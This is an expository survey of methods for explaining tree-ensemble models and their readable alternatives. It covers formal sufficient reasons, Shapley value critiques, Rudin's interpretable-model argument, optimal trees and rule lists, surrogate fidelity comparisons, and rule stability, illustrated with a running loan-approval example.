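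Audemard and colleagues proposed the majority reason, which is easier to compute for forests. It is a minimal set of conditions that fixes the votes of more than half the trees. An algorithm can check each tree separately, which is fast, but the result may contain conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the forest's decision. Suppose one tree refuses applicants with high debt, a second refuses those with low income and a third refuses those whose income is not low. One of the last two trees always votes to refuse, so high debt alone is a sufficient reason. A majority reason must also include income, to fix the vote of a second tree. LionForests rules can contain unnecessary conditions for the same reason.

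Tree-specific reasons for boosted trees rely on a similar shortcut, which adds up the worst output each tree could give while the chosen conditions hold. If the total still supports the decision, the conditions guarantee it, because no input that meets them can produce a worse total.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) tests how often such methods finish. Answer set programming describes a problem as logical rules and searches for the sets of facts that satisfy them, so it is easy to request every explanation instead of one. The paper compares it with PyXAI, a program that uses solvers for Boolean logic, on 20 data sets. The ensembles had 100 trees with at most six levels, and each method had 100 seconds per case.

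| Task | PyXAI finished | Answer set programming finished |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason, forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majority reason, forest | 100% | 98.7% |
| One contrastive explanation, forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| All contrastive explanations, forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| All majority reasons, forest | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

The worst-case results therefore do not prevent a lender from finding one sufficient reason for a forest of this size, but listing every explanation is usually infeasible.

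### Compiling the forest in advance

Ji and Darwiche do most of the computation once, before explaining any decision, by turning the forest into a logical circuit that represents all the inputs in a given class. The circuit sorts the trees' votes with a sorting network, which is a fixed series of pairwise comparisons. If three of five trees vote to refuse, the sorted votes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The third value is 1 exactly when at least three trees vote to refuse, so it gives the forest's decision. Because each vote is 0 or 1, the larger of two votes is their logical OR and the smaller is their AND, so the network consists of ANDs and ORs of the original tests.

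This step is fast, taking at most 7.11 seconds for forests of 15 to 100 trees with up to four levels, and at most 324 seconds for 1,000 trees. But to list explanations quickly, Ji and Darwiche must convert the circuit into a decision graph. This graph is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, and it never tests for a value that earlier tests on the same path have ruled out. The conversion can be very slow and produce very large graphs. For wine data, a forest of only 25 trees and 403 nodes produced graphs averaging 2.6 million nodes, and each took 53 minutes to build.

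Once the graphs were ready, listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than 0.04 seconds on average for 13 of the 19 data sets. The method suits an organization that uses one small forest for many decisions. Ji and Darwiche converted forests of at most 100 trees, and as few as nine for some data sets, so the results do not show that the method would work for an ensemble of several hundred deeper trees.

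### Can Shapley values credit irrelevant features?

Takemura and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison, describing it as a heuristic approximation without formal guarantees. That description does not fit TreeSHAP, which calculates its scores exactly. A more serious objection, from Marques-Silva and others, is that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to features that are irrelevant to the decision, meaning that they appear in no sufficient reason and therefore in no contrastive explanation.

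B's payment record is irrelevant to the refusal, but with all applicants as the background, its interventional score (−0.1275) is larger in size than the score for debt (+0.0875). These scores divide up the predicted default rate, which B's clean record does lower. Scores for the decision itself also give the record a nonzero value. If refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, v is 0.6 with nothing known, 1 with only debt known, 0.5 with only the payment record known, and 1 with both known. Debt then gets 0.45 and the payment record gets −0.05.

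A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of zero. Suppose two yes-or-no features divide applicants into four equal groups. One applicant has a predicted default rate of 20%, which would be 10% if either feature alone changed and 40% if both did. The average rate is also 20%, and both features get a Shapley value of zero. But if the lender refuses applicants with predicted rates above 15%, it refuses this applicant and would approve the loan if either feature alone changed.

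Changing the baseline fixes the scores in both examples, but not in general. Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores explain a difference from a baseline, and that this applicant does not differ from the average. If the background is the approved applicants instead, each feature gets 5 percentage points. The same change gives B's payment record a score of zero. But with three or more features, an irrelevant one can get credit even when the baseline is an approved applicant.

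A more complete answer is to change v, setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. B's debt gets 1, and A's debt and missed payment get 0.5 each. The objection therefore applies to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley's formula. But for an ensemble, the new v requires a coNP-complete check for each set of features. The new scores also don't show how much each feature changed the risk, so the usual scores remain more useful to a doctor who wants to know which measurements raised a patient's predicted risk.

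### Impossible inputs, too many reasons and low confidence

The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, which can add unnecessary conditions. In one of Takemura and colleagues' worked examples, a majority reason contains both x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ 3. The second condition follows from the first, but the encoding treats them as independent, so the second is included to rule out a number that is at most 2 and also greater than 3. Interventional Shapley values have a related weakness.

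Izza and colleagues show how to exclude impossible inputs by adding constraints, such as "if pregnant, then female". For a single tree, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time with such if-then constraints. But someone has to write the constraints, and if one wrongly excludes a real group of people, the guarantee no longer covers that group.

Reasons can also be long. In the cases where the search finished, the majority reasons that Takemura and colleagues found averaged 83 conditions on German credit data and 77 on census data. Several conditions can concern the same feature, but nobody could use a list that long. An explanation can be shorter if it allows exceptions. For an approved applicant in the loan example, the only sufficient reason includes both low debt and a clean payment record, but low debt alone is enough for 80% of the applicants who have it. However, calculating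 this share exactly over all possible inputs is #P-complete for an ensemble.

A decision may also have many reasons. Ji and Darwiche found an average of one sufficient reason per decision for iris flowers but 761 for radar signals, even though the radar forest had only 16 trees. For German credit, Takemura and colleagues found an average of 1,392 majority reasons per decision. Each reason is valid, so whoever runs the method can choose which to report. If A heard only about the missed payment, A could wait until it no longer counted and then be refused again because of the debt.

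Contrastive explanations are more manageable if the method reports only the smallest ones. In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, changing an average of one to two features was enough to reverse a decision, so the explanations were short. But this also means small errors in the data could change many decisions.

Finally, a sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the model's confidence in it. High debt is a sufficient reason for refusing both A and B, although their predicted default rates are 60% and 20%. For boosted trees that choose between two classes, Chagas and colleagues use a solver to find the lowest confidence among all inputs that satisfy a reason, and then search for a minimal reason that keeps confidence above a level the user sets.

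In the experiments, ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed a much lower confidence than the model's actual confidence in the case being explained. The new reasons guaranteed more and were only slightly longer. For A, "high debt" alone or "missed payment" alone guarantees only that the predicted default rate is at least 20%. A guarantee of at least 50% requires both conditions, which make up A's entire original path.

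## Fitting a small tree or rule list instead of explaining a large ensemble

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, instead of explaining models they can't. She reasons that an explanation is wrong for some people unless it always matches the model. If it does always match, it is a complete copy of the model, and a lender could use it instead of the original.

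The dilemma alone doesn't justify giving up ensembles. Rudin also needs a second premise, that a readable model can usually predict about as well.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong or unnecessary?

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behavior. This definition fits a surrogate model, and the dilemma is a strong objection to one. A surrogate that agrees with the lender's ensemble 90% of the time misdescribes 100 of 1,000 decisions. The lender can find those 100 by running both models, but this check won't reveal cases where the two models reach the same decision for different reasons.

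Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores with race as a variable and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A surrogate could then predict the scores well from a variable COMPAS never uses.

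An explanation can be accurate without copying the whole model. The rule "high debt guarantees refusal" matches the lender's model for every applicant with high debt, but the lender still needs the model for applicants with low debt. Sufficient reasons and exact Shapley values are also accurate without replacing the model. Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. This objection is stronger, since a letter that mentions only A's missed payment is accurate but doesn't warn A about the debt.

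An exact copy of an ensemble makes the original unnecessary only if people can understand the copy. A single tree could reproduce an ensemble of 500 trees perfectly but be so large that it is just as hard to understand.

Two of Rudin's practical arguments don't depend on the dilemma. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Complex scores are also hard to combine with outside information. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge could see that omission at once in a short list of rules but might not realize it when given only a score.

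### Finding the best small tree

CART chooses one split at a time, so a poor result doesn't prove that no good small tree exists. Optimal-tree methods search for the best tree as a whole. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimize

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λH

where ℓ(d) is the error of tree d, H is its number of leaves and λ is the penalty per leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. For the 1,000 loan applicants, with error measured as the share of wrong predictions, the main candidates are:

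| Tests in the tree | Leaves | Error | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (predict repayment for everyone) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Debt | 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Debt, then missed payments if debt is high | 3 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Debt, then missed payments for everyone | 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The tree with three leaves is best. Neither test reduces the error alone, so an algorithm that required an immediate improvement would stop before the first split. (CART would continue, because it measures impurity instead of errors, but it can go wrong in other ways.)

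Like the inTrees list, this tree predicts repayment for applicant B. The lender's 15% threshold implies that approving someone who defaults costs 5.7 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Lin and colleagues' method allows unequal costs. With these costs, the best tree still has three leaves but now reproduces all 1,000 of the lender's decisions.

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, so the algorithm, called GOSDT, uses branch and bound to avoid checking them all. Suppose it has already found the tree that scores 0.22 in the table. It then considers trees that split on debt and leave the high-debt group whole. Predicting repayment for that group produces 200 errors. Even if further tests predicted everyone else perfectly, the score would be at least 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22. No such tree can beat the one already found, so the algorithm discards them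 all without building them.

GOSDT also saves work by using the cases in each subproblem to identify it. Applicants with high debt and a missed payment form the same group whichever test comes first, so the algorithm solves that subproblem only once.

The resulting trees can be noticeably smaller than CART's. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine for the same standard test problem. The best methods at that time could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes.

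Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, made the search faster. They noticed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves, so their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of tests in the top levels while assuming greedy splits below. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results.

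Optimizing a tree usually improves its accuracy only slightly, however. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, although the difference reached ten points on some data sets.

### Rule lists and sums of small trees

The same approach works for rule lists, with the penalty applied to each rule instead of each leaf. An algorithm called CORELS found this list for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years:

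1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS proved in under a minute that no other list had a better balance of error and length. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that a short list can match a tree ensemble.

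Trees and lists are inefficient when several factors affect the outcome independently. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that rises by 1 if x₁ is positive and by another 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both positive. Two separate trees can represent this with three splits, one for x₁ in the first tree and two for x₂ and x₃ in the second. A single tree needs five, because it must repeat the tests of x₂ and x₃ under both branches of x₁.

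FIGS grows several small trees at once and adds up their outputs. At each step, it evaluates every possible split in the existing trees, as well as the option of starting a new tree. It chooses the option that most reduces the remaining error, and stops after a set number of splits. Unlike boosting, which finishes one tree before starting the next, FIGS can extend an earlier tree after starting a new one.

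FIGS outperformed a random forest of 100 trees on data about credit defaults and repeat offending, using fewer than 15 splits. Tan and colleagues also used FIGS, and a variant that adapts to different groups of patients, to build decision aids for children's emergency care. These had up to 20% higher specificity than CART's trees at the same sensitivity, so they cleared more of the healthy children without missing more of the sick ones. A leaf in FIGS doesn't give a prediction by itself, however, so readers have to find one leaf in each tree and add the values.

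Another way to keep a model readable is to limit the number of rules that apply to each prediction, instead of the total number of rules. Kanamori (2023), in *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble*, accepts that a weighted set of rules often needs to be large to be accurate, and adds a penalty for the average share of the rules that each case satisfies. On census income data, the model was 84.2% accurate and each person satisfied an average of 1.1 rules, compared with 83.0% and 3.8 rules for RuleFit. But the rules that a person fails also matter, because satisfying them would have changed the weighted total.

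### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's second premise relies on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

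where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains this in terms of smoothness. The curves near a complicated curve make similar predictions, and some of them are smoother. A larger region of accurate curves is likely to contain a simpler one.

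Noise in the outcomes enlarges the set. Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict all defaults. A complex model may fit this noise in the training data and then do worse on new cases, losing much of its advantage over simpler models. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker when the outcome is nearly certain given the inputs, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph.

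Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy test, which is to run several standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, the set may be large enough to justify searching for a simple model. For small trees, algorithms can list much of the set. On data from a home-equity credit challenge, Babbar and colleagues' fast method returned 542 trees, 528 of which scored within 0.01 of the best possible tree. Some of these could be the same model in different layouts, like the loan trees that test debt first or missed payments first, so the count may overstate the variety.

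None of this proves that a simple model exists for a particular problem. The argument depends on the assumption that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, and a set of thousands of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones. We also can't tell from the argument how simple the model will be. It could have ten rules, which would fit in a letter, or two hundred, which would not, and still be simpler than an ensemble.

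### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that became a well-known test of these ideas. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 features from credit bureau records. Entrants had to predict whether an applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did. According to Rudin, the organizers asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it.

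Rudin's group instead submitted a transparent additive model, rather than a tree or a rule list. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model divides the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a small scoring table that estimates the risk, and the model combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum. The tables also follow common sense, so a longer credit history, for example, can never raise the predicted risk.

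| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| CART tree | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. All five models used the yes-or-no features that Rudin's group had created for its own model, and these features improved the other models too. Without them, XGBoost's accuracy was 70.9%.

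The additive model's lead over XGBoost is small compared with the variation in accuracy between test samples, which was about two points. The forest's result also looks too low, because *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) reports an average of 72.2% for forests on the same data. The safest conclusion is that the transparent model was about as accurate as the black boxes.

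FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and Rudin's group received FICO's Recognition Award. The top score depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to read. FICO concluded that complex algorithms "can also be explainable", but Rudin concluded that this problem hadn't needed one.

Even the transparent model was too long to serve as an explanation for one applicant, so the group added short summaries. Rudin and Shaposhnik's method finds a rule that the applicant satisfies but no past applicant with the opposite prediction does. It first looks for the fewest conditions that exclude all those past applicants, then loosens the cut-offs to cover as many people as possible. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes one result in which all 594 people with an external risk estimate of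 63 or less and an average account age of 48 months or less were predicted to default.

For numerical features, the rules had an average of 2.14 conditions and covered an average of 1,020 of the 9,871 applicants. A lender could use them with any model, including an ensemble. But a rule is only guaranteed to hold for past applicants, and it can include features that the model doesn't use. Rudin and Shaposhnik therefore call these rules "summary-explanations".

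### How users of ensembles can reply

The FICO results can also be used to defend ensembles. The single tree was two percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, which would mean 2,000 more errors per 100,000 applicants. The model that matched XGBoost had ten scoring tables, so the results are better evidence for additive models than for small trees.

The gap in accuracy between a small tree and an ensemble can be much larger. In the household-income example, the single tree had only about half the boosted ensemble's R², although Rudin expects simple models to do well on noisy outcomes like income. The ten extracted rules show that a fairly simple and accurate model did exist, as Rudin would predict, but the researchers found it by fitting an ensemble first. Tan and colleagues also built an ensemble version of FIGS, because the small version overfits when it has too many splits.

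These examples suggest that analysts need to make the comparison for each problem, but many don't. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* lists trees and rule lists as transparent by design, then demonstrates its methods by explaining a random forest. It is a teaching guide and doesn't test the forest on new patients, so readers can't tell whether a small tree would have done as well. Rudin proposes requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

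Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are a newer alternative to tree ensembles. They are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of data tables, and can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. If one of them is more accurate than boosted trees on a given task, a small tree has a higher accuracy to match. They also have no decision paths, so a lender that switched to one could no longer use path-based methods. It would have to choose between a readable model and black-box explanations of the foundation model.

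### What a readable tree can still get wrong

Even small, optimal trees can have redundant conditions on their paths, so a lender would still need to remove them before giving an applicant a path as an explanation.

A readable model can also rely on the wrong variables. The first rule in the Florida list depends on sex, which anyone can see and object to. Another problem, which the four lines don't reveal, is that the list predicts arrests, and these depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

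Readability helps most when experts examine the model. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the models were readable, power engineers could point out mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. A small tree could still learn that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia, as one medical model did, but a doctor reading the tree would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

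## Whether extracted rules match the ensemble and survive new data

A lender that explains an ensemble with a separate set of rules has to show that the rules match the ensemble. A small tree doesn't need this check because the lender can quote the tree itself. Researchers measure the match by fidelity, which is how often the rules' predictions agree with the ensemble's, and by structural similarity, which is how far the rules use the same variables and splits.

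Suppose the lender describes its loan model with one rule that refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% and approves everyone else. The rule agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 90%. But it leaves out missed payments, one of the model's two variables, so it disagrees with the model on all 100 applicants with low debt and a missed payment. Fidelity can also be high when an explanation relies on a variable the model never uses, as Rudin argues may have happened with COMPAS.

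### Twelve methods on the same forests

The largest test of both measures is *Interpreting Random Forests*, which Lea Mairhöfer and colleagues published in November 2026. They grew random forests of 500 trees for 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and for 67 public data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. They applied 12 methods to each forest where the software allowed it, and fitted an ordinary decision tree to the real outcomes for comparison.

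Some of the methods fit surrogate models to the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. The simplest surrogates are a linear model and a CART tree. SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models) combines the two by growing a tree with a small additive model in each leaf. It fits one model to each side of every possible split, then chooses the split with the lowest total squared error.

Two other methods represent the forest with a single tree. One picks the "most representative tree", which is the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance to the others. The distance depends on which variables the trees split on and how near the top those splits are. The other method builds an artificial representative tree by repeatedly adding the split that brings it closest to the forest, and stops when further splits no longer bring it closer.

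The comparison also included four rule methods. inTrees took its rules from the forest, as usual. RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest grew new trees on the forest's predictions, so their results show how they perform as surrogates, which they were not designed to be.

To keep the explanations similar in size, Mairhöfer and colleagues required most trees to have at least 10% of the training cases in every leaf, which allows at most nine splits. They cut the inTrees and RuleFit models to about the same number of conditions and left SIRUS at its default of ten rules. They could not shrink the most representative tree because the method copies it whole.

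No method won on every aim. These are the leaders on the 67 public data sets:

| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Match the forest's variables | Most representative tree | Most representative tree |
| Use few decisions | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree |
| Predict the real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

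SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. The inTrees result is more surprising, because inTrees fits its rules to the real outcomes rather than to the forest's predictions. But inTrees had less competition, because the software for six of the 12 methods, including SLIM and node harvest, handled only numerical outcomes, and only three of the data sets with classes suited the SIRUS software. Most lending and diagnostic models predict classes, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods would work on them.

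In the simulations, the artificial representative trees used two to five decisions (splits or conditions). SIRUS used about 14 or 15, node harvest reached a median of 103, and the most representative tree reached 671. These counts understate SLIM's complexity because they include its splits but not the coefficients in its leaves. A SLIM tree with three splits and ten variables can have 40 coefficients and still count as three decisions. A related method, GUIDE, often made no splits and so counted as zero decisions, even though its single leaf contained a regression model.

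The main results are also ranks, which don't show how far apart the methods were. A lender would need to know whether the best surrogate misdescribes 1% or 20% of its decisions.

### Copying the forest's noise

One simulation used the team example from the tests of inTrees, in which a team wins if exactly one of two particular players takes part (an exclusive-or, or XOR, pattern) and the other 18 players make no difference. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but its structural similarity was low. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement in predictions does not justify treating an explanation's decisions as the forest's own.

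High structural similarity to the forest isn't always desirable. The result depends on two players, but neither predicts it alone, so a greedy tree can easily split first on an irrelevant player. The most representative tree had the highest structural similarity and included most of the irrelevant players. In a simulation with 92 irrelevant variables, it used all 92. The artificial representative tree and inTrees used only the two players who mattered. A coach would prefer to see only those two, but an auditor who needs to know which players affect the forest's predictions would want to see the irrelevant ones too.

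The structural measure is also coarse because it compares only which variables appear. A tree that splits debt at 80% would count as identical to one that splits it at 40%. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect score.

These results weaken the case for using extracted rules to explain an ensemble, but they matter less if the rules replace the ensemble. Sufficient reasons and exact Shapley values avoid the problem because they are computed directly from the ensemble.

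### Failed runs and archived software

Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes, and for one of those 13 it failed in eight of ten runs. Most of the failures were numerical errors. The artificial representative tree and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit on every run for two large data sets. RuleFit also failed completely on two classification data sets, and SLIM failed on some runs for four data sets. The averages therefore cover different data sets for different methods, so a method that fails on hard data sets can look better than it is.

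Mairhöfer and colleagues used recommended or default settings throughout, so tuning could change the rankings. They also left the CART surrogates unpruned, which may have disadvantaged those surrogates.

CRAN, the main archive of software for the R language, has removed the packages for three of the rule methods. It removed nodeHarvest in June 2022 and inTrees and sirus in January 2026, after their maintainers left technical problems unresolved. Old versions are still available, but a bank or hospital that adopted one would have to maintain it itself.

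### Why a few cases can change a whole tree

An explanation can match this year's ensemble but be out of date as soon as the lender refits the model. Single trees are especially prone to this because the feature chosen for a split is often only slightly better than another.

Suppose the lender has two measures of debt, X and Y, and each puts 500 of the 1,000 applicants in its high group. Of the 240 applicants who defaulted, 200 are high on X and 199 are high on Y. The gap in default rates between the high and low groups is 32.0 percentage points for X and 31.6 for Y, so X becomes the first test. If we remove two defaulters, 0.2% of the data, who are high on X but low on Y, the gaps become 31.8 and 32.0, and Y becomes the first test. Every applicant's path then begins with a different test, and the later splits divide different groups of applicants.

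The predictions may hardly change, because X and Y carry similar information. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the variation in predictions within a fixed leaf ("leaf regret") from the variation that comes from growing a different tree ("structural regret"). Structural regret vanishes if the tree's structure stabilizes as the sample grows, but near-ties like the one between X and Y can delay that.

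Other experiments confirm that stable predictions do not prove stable reasons. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), better settings for small trees reduced the spread of prediction errors by 22% but barely changed how similar the trees were to one another. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) refitted artificial representative trees and ordinary trees many times. The artificial trees always used the seven variables the forest split on most, including age, glucose and cholesterol. The ordinary trees always used the top two of these, never used the bottom two, and varied in their use of the rest. Yet the two kinds of tree made about equally stable predictions.

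### How often the same rules come back

To measure the stability of a rule list, researchers usually fit it twice on different data and calculate the Dice-Sorensen index. For lists A and B, it is

S = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If two lists of ten rules have seven rules in common, the index is 14/20, or 0.70. Differences in length also lower the index. For a list of ten rules and a list of 30 that contains all ten, it is 20/40, or 0.50.

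Two rules count as the same only if their cut-offs are identical, so without rounding, almost any method that splits continuous features would score zero. Bénard and colleagues therefore limited every method to the same ten-quantile cut-offs when they compared SIRUS with its rivals on 19 data sets. These are the scores on four credit and medical data sets:

| Data set | CART | Bayesian rule list | RuleFit | Node harvest | SIRUS |
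|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| German credit | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Heart disease | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

SIRUS had the best average rank, with scores from 0.55 to 0.87. On eight data sets with numerical outcomes, Bénard and colleagues found scores of 0.58 to 0.96 for SIRUS, 0.18 to 0.59 for RuleFit and 0.23 to 0.52 for node harvest. The 0.96 came from a list with a single rule. In this comparison, they chose SIRUS's threshold partly for stability, which gave SIRUS an advantage.

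RuleFit and node harvest can produce different rule lists from identical data because they start from randomly grown trees. SIRUS reduces this variation by growing about ten times as many trees as a typical forest, stopping when a second run on the same data would share about 95% of the rules. Bénard and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, SIRUS selects the same list from independent samples, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

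The experiments are only a mild test of whether the rules survive new data. They divide each data set into ten parts and train each model on nine of them, so any two models share eight-ninths of their training cases. Even so, a score of 0.66 on the German credit data means that about seven of SIRUS's 20 rules change from one fit to the next.

These results favor rule extraction when a researcher wants patterns that will recur, provided the method selects rules for their stability. *MOSS* (2025) goes further by making stability one of the explicit goals of the rule search. Other goals are needed because a model that predicts the average for everyone is stable but can't distinguish one person from another.

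The evidence is mixed on whether readable models fitted directly to the data are stable. CART was unstable on most data sets, but the Bayesian rule lists had the second-best average rank for stability, after SIRUS. They were less accurate, however. On the German credit data, their AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for SIRUS and 0.80 for a random forest. A newer additive model, CALM, uses small trees to decide when a feature's effect should depend on other features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) refitted it five times on overlapping parts of 24 data sets, and for 71% of the features the whole tree was the same every time. That figure includes features that CALM never split, whose trees are easier to reproduce.

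Rudin cites the Rashomon effect, the existence of many good models for the same data, in favor of simple models. But the more good models there are, the less likely an algorithm is to return to the same one after a small change in the data. A lender can use one small tree for years, and the reasons drawn from it will stay the same until the next refit. The lender shouldn't, though, present that tree as the only reasonable account of who defaults.

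### Intervals around Shapley values

Shapley values can change with the data too. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate an interval for each score without refitting the model. They keep the tests in the tree fixed and suppose that a few extra cases with unknown outcomes arrive at the leaves. If n of a leaf's N cases have the outcome and m extra cases arrive, the leaf's rate lies between

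n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m)

Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf rates. For applicant A, the interventional score for debt is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15

where the four rates are in the same order as in the table of the loan tree. To find the lowest possible score, the method places the extra cases one at a time, each in the leaf where it can lower the score most. With two extra applicants, the worst case is that both have low debt and a missed payment, and both default. That leaf's rate rises from 20% to 22/102, or 21.6%, and debt's score falls to 0.145. The highest possible score is 0.151. The interval for the missed payment is 0.207 to 0.213, so it still ranks above debt.

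Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with two patients and a tree that predicts diabetes. For a patient predicted not to have it, the size of the score was between 0.133 and 0.141 for blood glucose and between 0.122 and 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so a doctor could say that the two measurements mattered most but not which ranked first. For a patient predicted to have diabetes, glucose clearly ranked first, at 0.334 to 0.365. A less cautious version of the method averages over random placements of the extra cases instead of assuming the worst placement. This gives narrower intervals, and glucose ranked first for both patients.

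To check the intervals, Zhu and colleagues refitted each model 100 times on resampled data. Features with wider intervals tended to have scores that varied more across the refits, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. This shows that the method can identify the least reliable scores, but not that its intervals are wide enough. For forests, the intervals are approximate because the method may place an extra case in a combination of leaves that no real case could reach.

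The larger problem is that the interval is calculated with the tree's tests held fixed. In the example with two measures of debt, removing two applicants could take X out of the tree. Its interventional score would then drop to zero, far outside an interval like 0.145 to 0.151. The interval is therefore useful for spotting leaves with few cases, but it doesn't account for the chance that slightly different data would produce a different tree.

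### Do the highest-ranked features move the prediction?

A stable score can still be a poor guide to the model. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, test feature rankings by adding random noise to the top features and measuring how far the prediction moves. For a set S of features, they calculate

PG²(x, S) = E[(f(x′) − f(x))²]

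where f is the model, x is the original case and x′ is the case after the noise. They average the result over the top feature, the top two, and so on. Earlier versions of this test used the absolute change, which researchers had to estimate by random sampling. Squaring the change turns the calculation into a sum over pairs of leaves, which a computer can work out exactly in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

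Gajewski and colleagues also built a ranking that adds, at each step, the feature that most increases this measure. For boosted models with up to 40 trees, it agreed with path-dependent TreeSHAP about the top feature in only 13% to 57% of cases. Which ranking looked better depended on the test:

- With noise, the new ranking almost always won, as one would expect from a method built to maximize that measure.
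- When the researchers removed the top features and retrained the model, TreeSHAP won.
- When they replaced the top features with random values, the new ranking did better on house prices if it used small amounts of noise. There was no significant difference on the other two data sets.

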